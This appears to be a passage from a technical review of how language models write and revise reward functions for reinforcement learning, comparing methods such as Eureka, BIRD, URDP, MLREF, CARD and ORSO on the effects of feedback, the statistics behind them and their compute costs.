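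The plateau warning can't appear in the standard grid-world searches, because their probe runs last only 500 episodes. The other two warnings couldn't have appeared in the DoorKey search just described, because the success rate was above 20% in all three probe runs, which is too high for either threshold. Haiku must therefore have removed the flooding using only its old code, the bare results and a fixed list of common mistakes.

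The rule for reward hacking can also flag an agent that is making progress. Suppose a reward gives 0.5 for the key and 0.5 for the door. An agent that has learned both steps but rarely finds the goal receives about 1 per episode with a low success rate, so it triggers the warning although it has learned most of the task. On running tasks, which have no success test, the rule gives a false warning every time.

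Wang and colleagues removed each warning in turn. Without the reward-hacking warning, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%, which they took as a sign that the warning had been raising false alarms. Without the weak-bonus warning, success on DoorKey fell from 93% to 64%. But these are averages over three seeds, and success on KeyCorridor fell from 71% to 18% when they removed the plateau warning, which could not have appeared anyway. If chance can produce a drop of 53 points, the other two changes are weak evidence about which warnings help.

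### Advice that needs no training

A larger experiment with ten seeds compared three versions of the revision prompt, all of which included the success rate and mean reward. The fullest version also included the triggered warnings and the fixed list. The list contains an instruction not to add per-step bonuses, an explanation of the action numbers, and a note that a bonus of 0.1 may be too small.

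| Revision prompt | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Results, fixed list and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Results and fixed list | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |

On KeyCorridor, the fixed list accounts for 59 points of the 75-point gap between the barest and fullest prompts (95% interval for the 59 points: 32 to 84). On DoorKey it accounts for 19 of 29 points, but the interval for the 19 points, −11 to 48, includes zero.

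The warnings added 10 points on DoorKey and 16 on KeyCorridor, though both intervals include zero. The DoorKey difference comes entirely from one seed, which reached 1% with the list alone and 100% with the warnings. The other nine seeds average about 97% either way. Wang and colleagues suggest that the warnings may help in hard cases, but a single bad search could also be due to chance.

On KeyCorridor, rewards that Haiku revised using only the training results reached 11.5%, compared with 31.2% for unrevised rewards and 11.7% with no added reward. The gap between the revised and unrevised rewards could be due to chance, but nothing suggests that the results helped Haiku much.

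Much of the gain therefore came from advice that a designer could put in the first prompt, as Wang and colleagues did with the fuller prompt in their later comparison of one-shot and revised rewards. An automatic check found that none of the rewards in that comparison used invalid action numbers or undocumented information, so at least the most obvious interface errors were absent before training began.

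The training results may still be useful. With the fuller prompt, Haiku's one-shot rewards reached 79.2% on DoorKey and 52.1% on KeyCorridor, while revision with the fixed list reached 87.6% and 70.7%. But revision also had more attempts, so this gap doesn't isolate the effect of the training results either.

Extra information may even hurt performance. The grid worlds normally give the reward function a short description of each event, such as a door opening. When Wang and colleagues removed these descriptions, success on KeyCorridor rose from 55.2% to 86.8% over five seeds, while success on DoorKey hardly changed. They found that the descriptions could lead Haiku to write overly specific rewards. But KeyCorridor results vary so much that this rise, too, may be partly due to chance.

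### Thirty design choices

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tests 30 design choices, many of which concern feedback. The researchers switched on each choice in Eureka, RDA and CARD, wherever it applied, and ran five seeds on each of nine simulated tasks, six from Meta-World and three from MuJoCo. To make the tasks comparable, they divided each change in score by the standard deviation of the unmodified methods' scores on that task.

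Four choices clearly helped:

- **A four-turn history:** the language model sees four turns of the earlier conversation when it writes the next reward.
- **Summarised feedback:** the model receives the evaluation results in summarised form.
- **Ranking by task success:** the search uses task success to decide which rewards are best.
- **The best checkpoint by the reward's own measure:** the system saves the policy at intervals during training and judges the version that earned the most under its own candidate reward.

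Only the history and the summary change what the language model reads. Ranking by task success changes which reward it revises. The checkpoint rule changes which policy the system uses to judge the reward, and it needs no task score. This rule probably helps because a policy can deteriorate late in training, which makes a good reward look bad if the system judges only the final policy.

If none of the 30 choices helped, about 0.75 on average would still appear to help by chance with 95% intervals. Four appeared to help, which is more than that, but one could still be a false positive.

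The other 26 showed no clear benefit. They include the environment's source code, the full dialogue history, the numerical score and general tips on writing rewards. Wang and colleagues' fixed list had a large effect, but it included facts about one particular environment, and they gave it to Haiku, a smaller model than Claude Opus 5, which wrote the rewards for BIRD. Opus may have already learned most general advice in training.

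The test may also understate the effect of some choices, because the published methods already scored close to the maximum on three of the nine tasks (reaching a point, opening a window and closing a window), leaving little room for improvement.

The benefit of a longer history supports a common criticism of Eureka, that it shows the model only the previous round's best reward. *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (2025) describes a more structured memory, a table that records how often earlier rewards used each part of the environment's state and how successful those rewards were. It is less clear how to learn from the failures in such a record. *R²E* (2026), which describes another system for evolving rewards, leaves using failed and successful rewards together to future work.

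### Why component values mattered more in Eureka

When Ma and colleagues removed the component values from Eureka's reward reflection, the average score fell by 28.6%. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found no clear benefit from feedback on individual components. Both results could be right in several ways.

One possible explanation is that the tasks differ. The drop in Eureka was larger for robots with complex movements, whose rewards may need many terms. Most of BIRD's nine tasks involve simpler robots, so the component values may be less useful there.

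The language models differ too. GPT-4 may have needed the numbers to detect that one term was 60 times as large as another, whereas Opus 5 may be able to identify this risk from the code. Nobody has tested this explanation by running the same comparison with both models.

Component values may also add less when the model has other good information. BIRD averages their effect over different methods. RDA already returns a written critique of the behaviour, and CARD returns example episodes. Either can show that a robot never touched the object.

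Finally, the lack of a clear benefit does not rule out a small one on average or a larger one on a few tasks.

### Six methods and two simple recipes

The kind of feedback may not matter a great deal. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six methods. Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent and R∗ return the score and component values, CARD adds example episodes, and RDA uses a visual judge's score and comments. Only REvolve stood out from the rest, and it returns the same kind of information as Eureka, RF-Agent and R∗.

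REvolve returns the same kinds of information as Eureka, so its lead probably comes from keeping a population of rewards and combining them, or from the earlier information included in its prompt, rather than from better measurements of each training run. The comparison is less informative about CARD, which trained about a tenth as many policies.

The BIRD researchers then tried to build a better method from simple parts. Starting from RDA, they tested 24 configurations on four Meta-World tasks that still had room for improvement, and stopped at one they call ERA-U. It makes five additions to RDA:

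- The language model describes its design idea before writing the code.
- The system judges the best checkpoint by the reward's own measure.
- The visual judge gives a continuous score instead of choosing between 0, 0.5 and 1.
- The judge sees data on the simulator's state as well as pictures.
- The search keeps its current best reward unless a new one beats it.

A second version, ERA-S, is identical except that it ranks candidates by the benchmark's own reward, or by its success test on Meta-World.

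On the four development tasks, ERA-U scored 0.21 higher than RDA on a scale from 0 to 1 (interval from 0.11 to 0.32). Across all 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second in pairwise comparisons, and the order stayed the same when the researchers left out the development tasks. But the paper's text also implies that ERA-U ranks below REvolve, so ERA-U's advantage over REvolve is uncertain. ERA-S outperformed REvolve more clearly.

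These results show that a few simple choices can work well together, but not which one produced the gain. One of the last configurations before ERA-U already included the design idea but scored only 0.01 above RDA. The researchers then added the checkpoint rule, turned off early stopping and roughly tripled the training, from 13.5 to 40 million environment steps per search. Any of these changes could have produced most of the improvement.

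ERA-S and ERA-U are easier to compare because they differ only in how they rank candidates. ERA-S places higher, which fits the separate finding that ranking candidates by task success helps.

### Leaving the numbers to an optimiser

The BIRD researchers suspect that language models mainly adjust reward weights after the first round. If so, much of the feedback is used for a numerical task for which better tools exist.

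*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* offers indirect evidence. It measures the EPIC distance, which ignores potential-based shaping, between each round's best reward and the reference reward. This distance is 0 when two rewards make the same policies optimal and about 0.7 when they are unrelated. On Meta-World, rewards from Eureka, RDA and CARD were about 0.2 from the reference and did not get closer over five rounds. Across 40 combinations of method and task, which include a fourth method, the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten.

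The searches therefore improved the policies without rediscovering the expert's reward. The structure of the rewards may still have changed, because two rewards with very different terms can be equally far from the expert's.

*Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025 preprint) reports that in 75% of the cases where a revision by Eureka lowered the score, the language model had changed only the weights. On one task, the model kept switching between the same few settings. This supports the idea that language models are poor at tuning numbers, but the 75% figure isn't compared with the rate among successful revisions. If 75% of those also changed only the weights, such edits would be no riskier than others.

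In the URDP system, a language model proposes the terms of the reward, and Bayesian optimisation sets their weights. The optimiser tries some weights in training, fits a statistical model to the resulting scores and uses that statistical model to choose the next weights to try.

URDP also uses the drafts to guide this search. If 12 of 16 drafts contain a similar term, that term's uncertainty is 1 − 12/16 = 0.25. The optimiser divides differences in each weight by the uncertainty of its term, so a change in this term's weight counts as four times its actual size. The search therefore examines the weights of common terms in finer steps.

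With the same number of training runs, URDP averaged a success rate of 0.68 on the two-handed tasks, compared with 0.47 for Eureka. On ManiSkill2 the figures were 0.79 and 0.45. An ablation still chose the terms and set the weights in separate steps, but a language model set the weights using Eureka's style of reflection instead of the optimiser. This version did worse than URDP at the same budget, which is the most direct evidence that the optimiser itself helps. The treatment of uncertainty seems less important, since URDP needed about 80% as many training runs as ordinary Bayesian optimisation to do equally well.

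Li, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *R∗*, also separate a reward's structure from its numbers, but they tune the numbers without trying each setting in training. The system exchanges terms between earlier rewards to create new structures. A language model writes programs that compare two short recordings, A and B, and choose the better one. The system then adjusts the reward's numbers to fit these choices, using

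P(A is better) = 1 / (1 + exp(G_B − G_A))

where G_A and G_B are the total rewards for the two recordings. If the programs prefer A, the adjustment raises G_A relative to G_B. *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (2024) used a related method earlier, correcting a reward's parameters when rankings of the robot's attempts disagreed.

This saves training runs, but the quality of the numbers is limited by how well the programs choose between recordings. Li and colleagues report that R∗ outperformed strong competitors and human-designed rewards. In BIRD's comparison, however, R∗ did not consistently beat Eureka, the method it builds on.

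### Giving each component credit

*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula instead of a numerical search. It keeps a pool of reward components, called modules, and builds each reward from a weighted selection of them. A module's weight depends partly on the language model's rating of its importance and partly on how closely its value followed the task score during training, allowing for a delay between the two. If none of a round's new versions comes close enough to the best earlier score, the system returns to the previous pool.

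A module's correlation with the score is an imperfect guide to its value. The output of a module that keeps a humanoid upright may stay nearly constant throughout training because the module works. Its correlation with running speed would then be close to zero, even if the robot would fall without it. The language model's assessment can compensate for this, but only if the model identifies the problem.

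In tests on 17 tasks, MLREF scored 25.2% higher than the best competitor on the group Liu and colleagues call locomotion and 6.6% higher on manipulation. The cabinet task again inflates the locomotion figure, accounting for roughly 0.6 of MLREF's 0.66-point lead over RF-Agent. MLREF had the best average on manipulation but came first on only two of the ten tasks.

Liu and colleagues tested the system on three tasks with parts of it removed. The first three columns show the score on each task. The fourth shows the average of those scores as percentages of the full system's scores, and the last shows the same average without block stacking.

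| Version | Four-legged robot | Block stacking | Bottle cap | Average | Without block stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 12.47 | 0.313 | 0.987 | 100% | 100% |
| No module pool | 11.51 | 0.085 | 0.988 | 73.2% | 96% |
| No weight formula | 11.68 | 0.044 | 0.829 | 63.9% | 89% |
| No reflection | 9.58 | 0.057 | 0.639 | 53.3% | 71% |

Block stacking has a large effect on these averages, although the full system scored low on it, with a standard deviation of 0.244. Without that task, the pool makes almost no difference and the weight formula makes a modest one. Reflection, in which the language model analyses the task and the results before proposing changes, still seems to matter.

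Liu and colleagues use reflection at two stages. Before the first training run, the language model analyses the task description and the environment's code. After each round, it compares the latest results with the best earlier ones. The ablation removes both steps, so the drop in performance could come from poorer preparation, poorer use of the training results or both.

### What would settle the question

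Wang and colleagues would mainly need more searches to find out whether the warnings help in the grid worlds. They ran ten searches per prompt. Given the variation they observed, they would need 75 to 80 to have about an 80% chance of detecting differences of 10 points on DoorKey and 16 on KeyCorridor.

To test whether component values help, researchers could have a language model revise each reward in a set of failed ones several times independently. For each reward, every prompt would contain the same code, score and general advice. One version would add the correct component values, and another would add the same values with the component names shuffled. If both led to equally good revisions, the model would not be benefiting from knowing which value belongs to which component. The test should include a small and a large model, and both simple tasks and ones that need many reward terms,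 because differences in model size and task complexity are the most likely reasons why Eureka and BIRD disagree.

MLREF's two kinds of reflection need separate ablations. To compare language models with optimisers, researchers could fix the terms of a reward and let each adjust the weights over the same number of training runs. In an ordinary search, they should also record whether each revision changed the terms or only the numbers, and how often each kind of revision raised the score.

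## Which tasks gain from revision and which lose

Even accurate feedback helps little if the reward is not what limits the agent. The agent may need more training, or it may already learn well enough from the environment's own reward. Wang and colleagues use a statistical argument to predict which tasks should gain from revision. On several of their 13 tasks, revision achieved nothing or did worse than adding no reward.

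### Differences between rewards and differences between runs

Let f be the reward function and J the success rate at the end of one training run. J varies because the language model writes different reward functions, and also because two runs with the same function can turn out differently. The total variance is the sum of two terms:

Var[J] = Var_f(E[J | f]) + E_f(Var[J | f])

E[J | f] is the average result over many runs with the same reward function f. The first term measures how much these averages differ between reward functions. The second measures how much the results of runs with the same function vary, averaged over the functions.

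Suppose half of all drafts always lead to a success rate of 100% and the other half always lead to 0%. Every result is 0.5 away from the mean of 0.5, so the variance is 0.25, all of it in the first term. Replacing the bad drafts with good ones would double the average success rate. Now suppose every draft leads to 100% in half of its runs and 0% in the other half. The variance is again 0.25, but all of it is in the second term. The drafts are equally good, so changing the training would help more than changing the draft.

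Revision changes only the reward function, so by this argument it can reduce only the first term. Wang and colleagues therefore expect revision to help most on tasks where that term is larger.

The argument assumes that revised rewards are much like the first drafts. Even if every draft works in half its runs, a revised reward might guide the agent better and work in every run, which would reduce the second term too. A large first term shows that a better reward would help, but it is no reason to prefer revision to best-of-N selection, which also gets rid of bad drafts.

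Wang and colleagues estimated the two terms by training each of five generated reward functions with the same five seeds, for 25 runs per task. They attribute a difference to the reward if one reward does better than the others whatever the seed, and to the seed if one seed does better whatever the reward. The residual is the remainder, which includes cases where a seed suits one reward but not another. The table gives each share of the variance with its 95% interval. Reacher is a simulated two-jointed arm that has to reach a target, and Hopper is a one-legged robot that has to hop forward.

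| Task | Reward function | Seed | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% (66–100) | 0% (0–13) | 4% (0–26) |
| KeyCorridor | 50% (0–90) | 0% (0–51) | 50% (6–94) |
| Reacher | 19% (0–70) | 23% (0–100) | 57% (0–86) |
| Hopper | 7% (0–63) | 30% (0–81) | 63% (13–93) |

With a fixed reward function, results still vary with the seed and the residual, so those two columns make up the second term of the formula. On Hopper, they together account for 93% of the variance.

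The estimates follow the predicted order, since revision raised success a great deal on DoorKey and KeyCorridor but little on Hopper. Only the DoorKey interval, however, is narrow enough to show that the reward function accounts for more of the variance than everything else. On KeyCorridor, it could account for anywhere from none to almost all of the variance.

Five reward functions are a small sample even for DoorKey. If 58% of drafts work on this task, as the one-shot results suggest, five drafts would all work or all fail about 8% of the time. The share of variance due to the reward function would then have been near zero instead of near 100%. The best of three drafts also did almost as well as revision on DoorKey, so the clearest support for the variance argument comes from a task that did not need revision.

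### Tasks where revision did not help

On several tasks, revised rewards did no better than one-shot rewards or the environment's own reward, even though the revised version had more training episodes and more advice in its prompt. The table gives average success rates over ten seeds.

| Task | Environment's own reward | One-shot | Revised | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap: get past lava to a goal | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
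| FourRooms: find a goal in four connected rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup: move a ball, then use a key to reach a box | 0.0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| MultiRoom: cross six rooms | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| ObstructedMaze: find a hidden key in a blocked maze | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| Reacher: reach a target | 65.0% | 77.0% | 73.7% | 75.4% |

On LavaGap and FourRooms, the agents did best with no added reward. Revision recovered only part of the loss caused by the one-shot reward. On FourRooms, the remaining gap of 3.9 points could easily be due to chance. The one-shot reward's loss of 7.3 points is harder to attribute to chance, and the hand-written reward did even worse.

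FourRooms has no key to pick up or door to unlock, which may be why added rewards do badly there. Until the agent finds the goal, a reward function can reward only its movement, some of which will be in the wrong direction. LavaGap is a small grid in which agents often reach the goal unaided, so an extra reward helps less and can still draw them away from the goal. Wang and colleagues did not test either explanation.

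The smaller version of DoorKey shows the same pattern, except that revision recovered the loss. Agents solved it almost every time with the environment's own reward, 85.3% of the time with a one-shot reward, and 99.7% of the time after revision. The designer could have avoided the loss by adding nothing to the environment's reward. The revision loop cannot show this because it never tests the environment's own reward as a candidate. Including it would be a simple improvement.

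On BlockedUnlockPickup, no method succeeded in even 1% of episodes. Wang and colleagues conclude that reward shaping alone cannot solve the task. That may be too strong, since every run used PPO and a few thousand episodes. Revision doesn't help on such a task because the language model receives a success rate near zero for every version, which doesn't show whether the last change was an improvement. Feedback on partial progress, such as how often the agent moved the ball, might help.

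Revision had the highest average success rate on one other hard task, FetchReach, in which a robot arm with seven joints has to reach a target. It averaged 12.8%, compared with 7.5% for a one-shot reward and 6.5% for the environment's own reward. Its improvement over the environment's reward is statistically significant, but the task remains mostly unsolved.

### A false alarm in the running tasks

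Hopper and HalfCheetah, a simulated two-dimensional runner, exposed a fault in the feedback itself. Neither task has a finish line. The environment's own reward pays for forward speed and subtracts a cost for large movements, and Hopper also earns a bonus for staying upright. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a replacement for this reward and revised it after probe runs of 200 episodes. The original version of the loop went wrong as follows:

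1. The environment never reports a success, because the task does not define one. The recorded success rate is therefore 0% however well the robot runs.
2. The mean reward per episode is about 2,000, since the robot earns something on every step.
3. These results meet both conditions for the reward-hacking warning (a mean reward above 0.5 and a success rate below 20%), so the program gives it after every probe run.
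4. Haiku receives the warning and removes parts of the reward that were helping the robot to run.
5. The next probe run again records no successes, so the same warning returns.

A better reward cannot end this cycle. A robot that runs faster earns more reward but still never succeeds, so both good and bad rewards trigger the warning. The usual condition for stopping early, a 95% success rate, also cannot be met.

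Eureka's advice to rewrite the whole function when the success rate stays near zero could fail in the same way. Ma and colleagues avoided the problem on their running tasks by reporting speed as the task score. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* likewise scores Hopper and HalfCheetah by how far the robot travels. Running tasks can therefore provide a usable score for revision, and the problem came from applying a success test to tasks with no defined success condition.

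Wang and colleagues fixed the loop by dropping the success rate and comparing the two halves of each probe run. If the average return (total reward per episode) in the second half is less than 90% of that in the first, as when it goes from 400 to 350, the program reports a decline. If the two halves differ by less than 5%, as with 400 and 410, it reports that learning has stalled. In the new prompt, they also suggest bonuses for speed and stability and ask Haiku to keep them below 10% of a typical episode's return.

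The false warning disappeared, but the scores hardly changed. The table shows the average return over the last 100 episodes of final training runs that lasted 1,000 episodes.

| Reward | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Environment's own | 1,864 | 453 |
| One-shot | 2,190 | 485 |
| Revised, with the false alarm | 2,040 | 525 |
| Revised, after the repair | 2,215 | 472 |

On Hopper, the faulty loop scored higher than the repaired one. On HalfCheetah it scored lower, but the standard deviations were between about 400 and 750, so differences of 150 or 175 points mean little. The repaired version also had only six seeds, compared with ten for the others. The edits to the reward code show that the false alarm misled Haiku, but it is unclear from the scores how much harm this did.

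Training for longer made a much larger difference. When Wang and colleagues trained Hopper on the environment's own reward for 1,600 episodes, the return reached 882. The faulty revision loop used the same total number of episodes but reached 525, because up to 600 of them went to probe runs whose policies it then discarded. The repaired loop's return of 472 also came from a shorter final run, of 1,000 episodes, so comparing it with 882 is not a fair test of the two rewards. After equal final runs of 1,000 episodes, the revised rewards did about as well as the environment's own. Finding out which reward is better for a well-trained robot would require a final run of 1,600 episodes on the revised reward too.

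The variance estimates may explain why better rewards had so little effect on Hopper. The one-shot results had a standard deviation of 101 points. If 7% of that variance came from the reward function, differences between reward functions would account for a standard deviation of only about 27 points. Even at 63%, the top of the interval, that figure would be about 80 points, whereas the extra 600 episodes added 429.

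### Probe runs that end too soon

A revision loop can also replace a good reward when the success test is valid but the probe run is too short. Suppose an agent needs 700 episodes with a given reward to succeed reliably. If the probe run stops at 500, the success rate is still low, so the language model rewrites a reward that only needed more training time. Wang and colleagues' loop doesn't return to earlier versions, so if the rewrite is worse, the good reward is lost.

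They tested probe runs of three lengths, with three seeds each:

| Task | 300 episodes | 500 episodes | 800 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 67% | 100% | 98% |
| KeyCorridor | 49% | 40% | 100% |

The figures are success rates after the final training. On KeyCorridor, success rose from 49% with the shortest probe runs to 100% with the longest. The 67% on DoorKey comes from one search that failed completely and two that succeeded.

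Longer probe runs probably help on KeyCorridor, but the test is small, and the standard length of 500 episodes did slightly worse than 300. Results on this task also vary widely between repetitions of the same procedure. The standard procedure averaged 87% over ten seeds in the main experiment, while four smaller repetitions averaged 71%, 55%, 53% and 40%. If about 60% of searches succeed regardless of probe length, three successes in a row would occur 22% of the time.

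The hacking warning may also raise false alarms on KeyCorridor, where success rose from 71% to 100% without it, but the same uncertainty applies. Keeping the hacking warning and removing the one about weak bonuses also gave 100%.

Other tests of the hacking warning gave conflicting results. If the warning does harm on KeyCorridor, making it rarer should help. Wang and colleagues made it rarer by raising the mean reward needed to trigger it from 0.5 to 1.0, and success fell from 53% to 48%. When they lowered the trigger to 0.3, which makes the warning more common, success was 74%. The warning can also appear only when the success rate is below a cutoff. Lowering that cutoff from 20% to 10% makes the warning rarer too, but in that test success rose from 35% to 47%. Each average comes from at most five seeds, with standard deviations of roughly 35 to 50 points. The warning is certainly a false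 alarm in the running tasks, where this follows from the rule itself, but on KeyCorridor that remains a reasonable guess.

### What a designer can check first

The simplest precaution is to train on the environment's own reward for as many steps as the whole search would use. This would have shown that Hopper mainly needed more training and that agents did better on LavaGap and FourRooms without the generated rewards. The test needs several seeds, since results on LavaGap varied widely. If a task's own reward is too sparse to learn from, the test shows little beyond the need for some added reward.

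A designer can train several first drafts of the reward before deciding whether to revise any of them. Training eight drafts with two seeds each takes 16 runs, and the designer can keep the best of the eight. If most drafts work, revision can add little. If the same few drafts work with both seeds and the others fail with both, the quality of the reward matters, but choosing one of the working drafts may be enough. If a draft works with one seed and fails with the other, longer training or different training settings may help more than a new reward.

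Revision can help most when the first drafts make some progress on the task but don't complete it. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, for example, with a budget of 16 candidates, more rounds of revision helped on three of the four tasks that had clear room for improvement. If every draft scores zero, the designer first needs feedback that measures partial progress. Eight failures do not prove that first drafts will never work, though, because eight in a row would fail about 5% of the time even if 31% of drafts worked.

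The environment should also provide state information and intermediate steps that the reward function can use. Wang and colleagues' largest gains came in grid worlds that report the agent's position and what it is carrying, and whose tasks break down into steps such as finding a key and opening a door. They do not claim that their method would work from raw images. Having such steps does not guarantee success either, since every method failed on BlockedUnlockPickup, which has four.

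A designer who already has a competent policy can test the feedback rules without extra training by checking whether that policy's results trigger a warning. Any HalfCheetah policy that runs well would have set off the hacking warning at once.

The right length for a probe run is harder to choose in advance. If one reward is known to work, its learning curve shows roughly when success begins to rise, and a probe run should continue well past that point. But the agent may learn more slowly from another reward, and if no reward has worked on the task yet, the designer has no curve to use as a guide.

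## What revision costs in training samples and compute

Revision also takes more samples and compute when probe runs are longer, because every candidate reward needs one. Researchers measure this use in environment steps, hours and calls to the language model. A search that uses little of one can still use a lot of another.

### Counting the training runs

Eureka runs five searches per task, each with five rounds of 16 rewards, so it trains up to 400 policies per task and up to 11,600 for all 29 tasks. The other procedures in the table are much smaller.

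| Procedure | Training runs | Length of each run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid worlds, one-shot | 1 | 3,000 episodes | 3,000 episodes |
| Grid worlds, revised | up to 4 | three of 500 episodes, one of 3,000 | up to 4,500 episodes |
| BIRD, most tasks | 40 | 1 million steps | 40 million steps |
| BIRD, robots that assist a person | 40 | 20 million steps | 800 million steps |
| Eureka, one search | 80 | varies by task | 80 runs |
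| Eureka, five searches | 400 | varies by task | 400 runs |

Revision adds at most 50% to training in the grid worlds. On the simulated robots, the shorter probe runs of Wang and colleagues add as much as 60% on the running tasks, where the final run lasts 1,000 episodes, but only 20% on FetchReach, where it lasts 3,000.

Some measures of learning speed leave out the training used to revise the reward. Wang and colleagues count the episodes an agent needs to reach 80% success, and on both DoorKey tasks agents need fewer with the revised rewards than with the hand-written ones. The count starts only once the reward is final, so it omits up to 1,500 probe episodes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and report the total budget separately.

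### Steps, hours and model calls

Parallel simulation generates environment steps quickly. Isaac Gym, the simulator Eureka uses, runs on a graphics processor (GPU), and Ma and colleagues say that it makes policy learning up to 1,000 times faster.

Even with plenty of processors, revision takes longer than best-of-N selection because each new round cannot start until the language model has received the results of the previous one. Only the candidates within a round can be trained in parallel. With 80 processors, all five Eureka searches could finish in the time of five training runs, while 400 independent drafts on 400 processors would take the time of one.

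The number of steps is a poor guide to computing time. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, an average search took about 5 hours on eight processor cores for a Meta-World task. On one high-end GPU, it took about 7.5 hours for a task in which the robot assists a person and 24 hours for a humanoid task. The humanoid search had only a twentieth as many steps as the assistance search, so each step took roughly 60 times as much GPU time. The two groups of tasks use different simulators and learning algorithms, and training for the assistance tasks runs entirely on the GPU as one compiled program.

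About 1,500 searches used roughly 200,000 language model calls and 2.2 billion tokens, the word fragments by which providers usually charge. Each search averaged about 130 calls and 1.5 million tokens. At illustrative prices of $5 per million tokens and 5 cents per hour on one processor core, the tokens for an average search would cost about $7, while training for a Meta-World task would cost about $2. When simulation is this cheap, saving on model calls can matter more than saving on training.

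On a physical robot, training is by far the larger cost. A robot that takes 20 actions per second needs about 14 hours for a million steps. The 40 million steps of a standard BIRD search would take 23 days without a break, and the 800 million steps of an assistance task would take well over a year. A physical robot can't run faster than real time, as a simulation can, and testing candidates in parallel requires more robots. Someone also has to reset the scene between episodes and repair the damage that untrained policies cause.

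### Searching in simulation before using the robot

The usual way around this is to search in simulation and bring only finished policies to the robot. *DrEureka* (2024), from several of the researchers behind Eureka, has a language model design both the reward and the variations in the simulated physics. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the method works as follows:

1. A Eureka search finds a reward in simulation. The prompt also asks for stable, smooth motion, since a policy that jerks its joints could damage a real robot.
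2. The system varies each physical parameter, such as friction, and records the range in which the trained policy still succeeds.
3. The language model chooses ranges within these limits for domain randomisation, which means training under varying physics so that the policy does not depend on one exact simulation.
4. New policies train under these settings, and the researchers compare them on the real robot.

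The method therefore needs to test only a few policies on the real robot and trains none on it. The researchers compared the method with two existing human-designed configurations. They also tried it on a new task, in which a four-legged robot balances and walks on a yoga ball for as long as possible. This task had no existing settings for the language model to improve on.

Under this arrangement, the reward search uses no data from the real robot, so it will not reveal when a reward works only because of an error in the simulator. Varying the physics makes such a reward less likely to produce a successful policy.

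### Training fewer candidates

CARD reduces the number of training runs rather than the compute each one uses. In *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) have the language model write one reward per round. The system always trains a policy on the first reward and records successful and failed episodes from that run. Before training a policy on a revised reward, it scores these recordings with the new code.

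Ideally, a reward should score every success higher than every failure, but Sun and colleagues accept one that ranks the recordings correctly at least 80% of the time. If a reward falls short, the system skips the training run and gives the language model the ranking accuracy and details of two episodes. On a door-unlocking task, the first revision achieved nothing. After this kind of feedback, the model added a large reward for completing the task, and the success rate rose considerably.

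The score for an episode of T steps is

(1/T) · Σ γᵗrₜ

where rₜ is the reward on step t. Sun and colleagues divide by the length because successful episodes often end early, so a long failure could otherwise collect more reward than a short success. But this also hides a serious fault. Consider a useless reward function that gives 1 on every step, with γ = 0.99. A success that ends after 50 steps scores 0.79 and a failure that lasts 500 steps scores 0.20, so the reward passes. In training, however, the agent maximises the total without dividing by length. That total is about 40 for the success and 99 for the failure, so the agent would learn to avoid finishing the task.

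The check also needs at least one recorded success and one failure. If the first policy never succeeds, the check can't rank anything, even though this is when a designer would most want to avoid more failed runs.

Sun and colleagues tested CARD with GPT-4 on six Meta-World and six ManiSkill2 tasks. They report that it matched or beat the other methods, including Eureka, on all 12 tasks and the expert-written reward on ten. CARD used an average of 14,182 tokens per task, compared with 662,883 for Eureka, which is about 47 times as many. Nearly all of this reduction comes from writing three rewards instead of 96, since the average call was only about a third shorter. Writing fewer rewards also reduces training more than the ranking check does, because the check can skip at most two of the three runs.

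A third revision helped on the harder tasks, such as unlocking a door, but performance fell considerably on two other tasks. Sun and colleagues suspect that the language model made unwanted changes to a reward that already worked.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested CARD on Meta-World and MuJoCo tasks with four training runs per search, compared with 40 for the other methods. CARD scored lower than the others, but the gap was smaller than a tenfold difference in steps would suggest. The paper takes this as evidence that more candidates within a round bring diminishing returns. The gap may also be small because most of the Meta-World tasks are easy, so a few attempts are often enough. The result doesn't show that the ranking check helped, because the check worked only on Meta-World and let every reward through on the MuJoCo tasks.

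### Dividing training time among candidates

A designer with many candidate rewards need not train with each one for equally long. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) treats choosing among them like dividing coins among slot machines with unknown payouts. Training too long with the reward that does best at first may mean missing a better one, but training for a long time with every candidate wastes compute.

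ORSO gives each candidate reward function its own policy and divides training into turns, each about 1% as long as a normal training run. At every turn, it uses a selection rule to choose one candidate, trains that candidate's policy further, measures the task score and updates its estimate of the candidate. Good candidates gradually receive more turns. Choosing between them is harder than choosing between slot machines with fixed odds, because a policy's score changes as it learns, so a candidate that looks poor now may become the best later.

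Zhang, Hong and colleagues tested ORSO on six Isaac Gym tasks, with four to 16 candidate rewards at a time and total budgets of five, ten or 15 normal training runs. A budget of five runs is enough to train only five candidates to the end, but ORSO can use it to give all 16 a trial. At the largest budget, ORSO's task score was 56% higher than the usual strategy's, which trains every candidate for the same length of time. With one GPU, ORSO matched policies trained on the expert-written rewards about as quickly as the usual strategy did with up to eight GPUs. These times are estimates based on how long one PPO update takes.

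The method comes with a guarantee about regret, which is the gap between the score of the best possible policy and that of the policy in training. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret that any one candidate accumulates over all its turns is at most

6d√(n + 1) + 5c√((n + 1) · ln(K ln T / δ))

Here n is the number of turns the best candidate has had, K is the number of candidates, T is the total number of turns and c is a constant. The coefficient d is larger when the best candidate learns more slowly. The limit grows only with the square root of n, so a poor candidate receives a shrinking share of the training.

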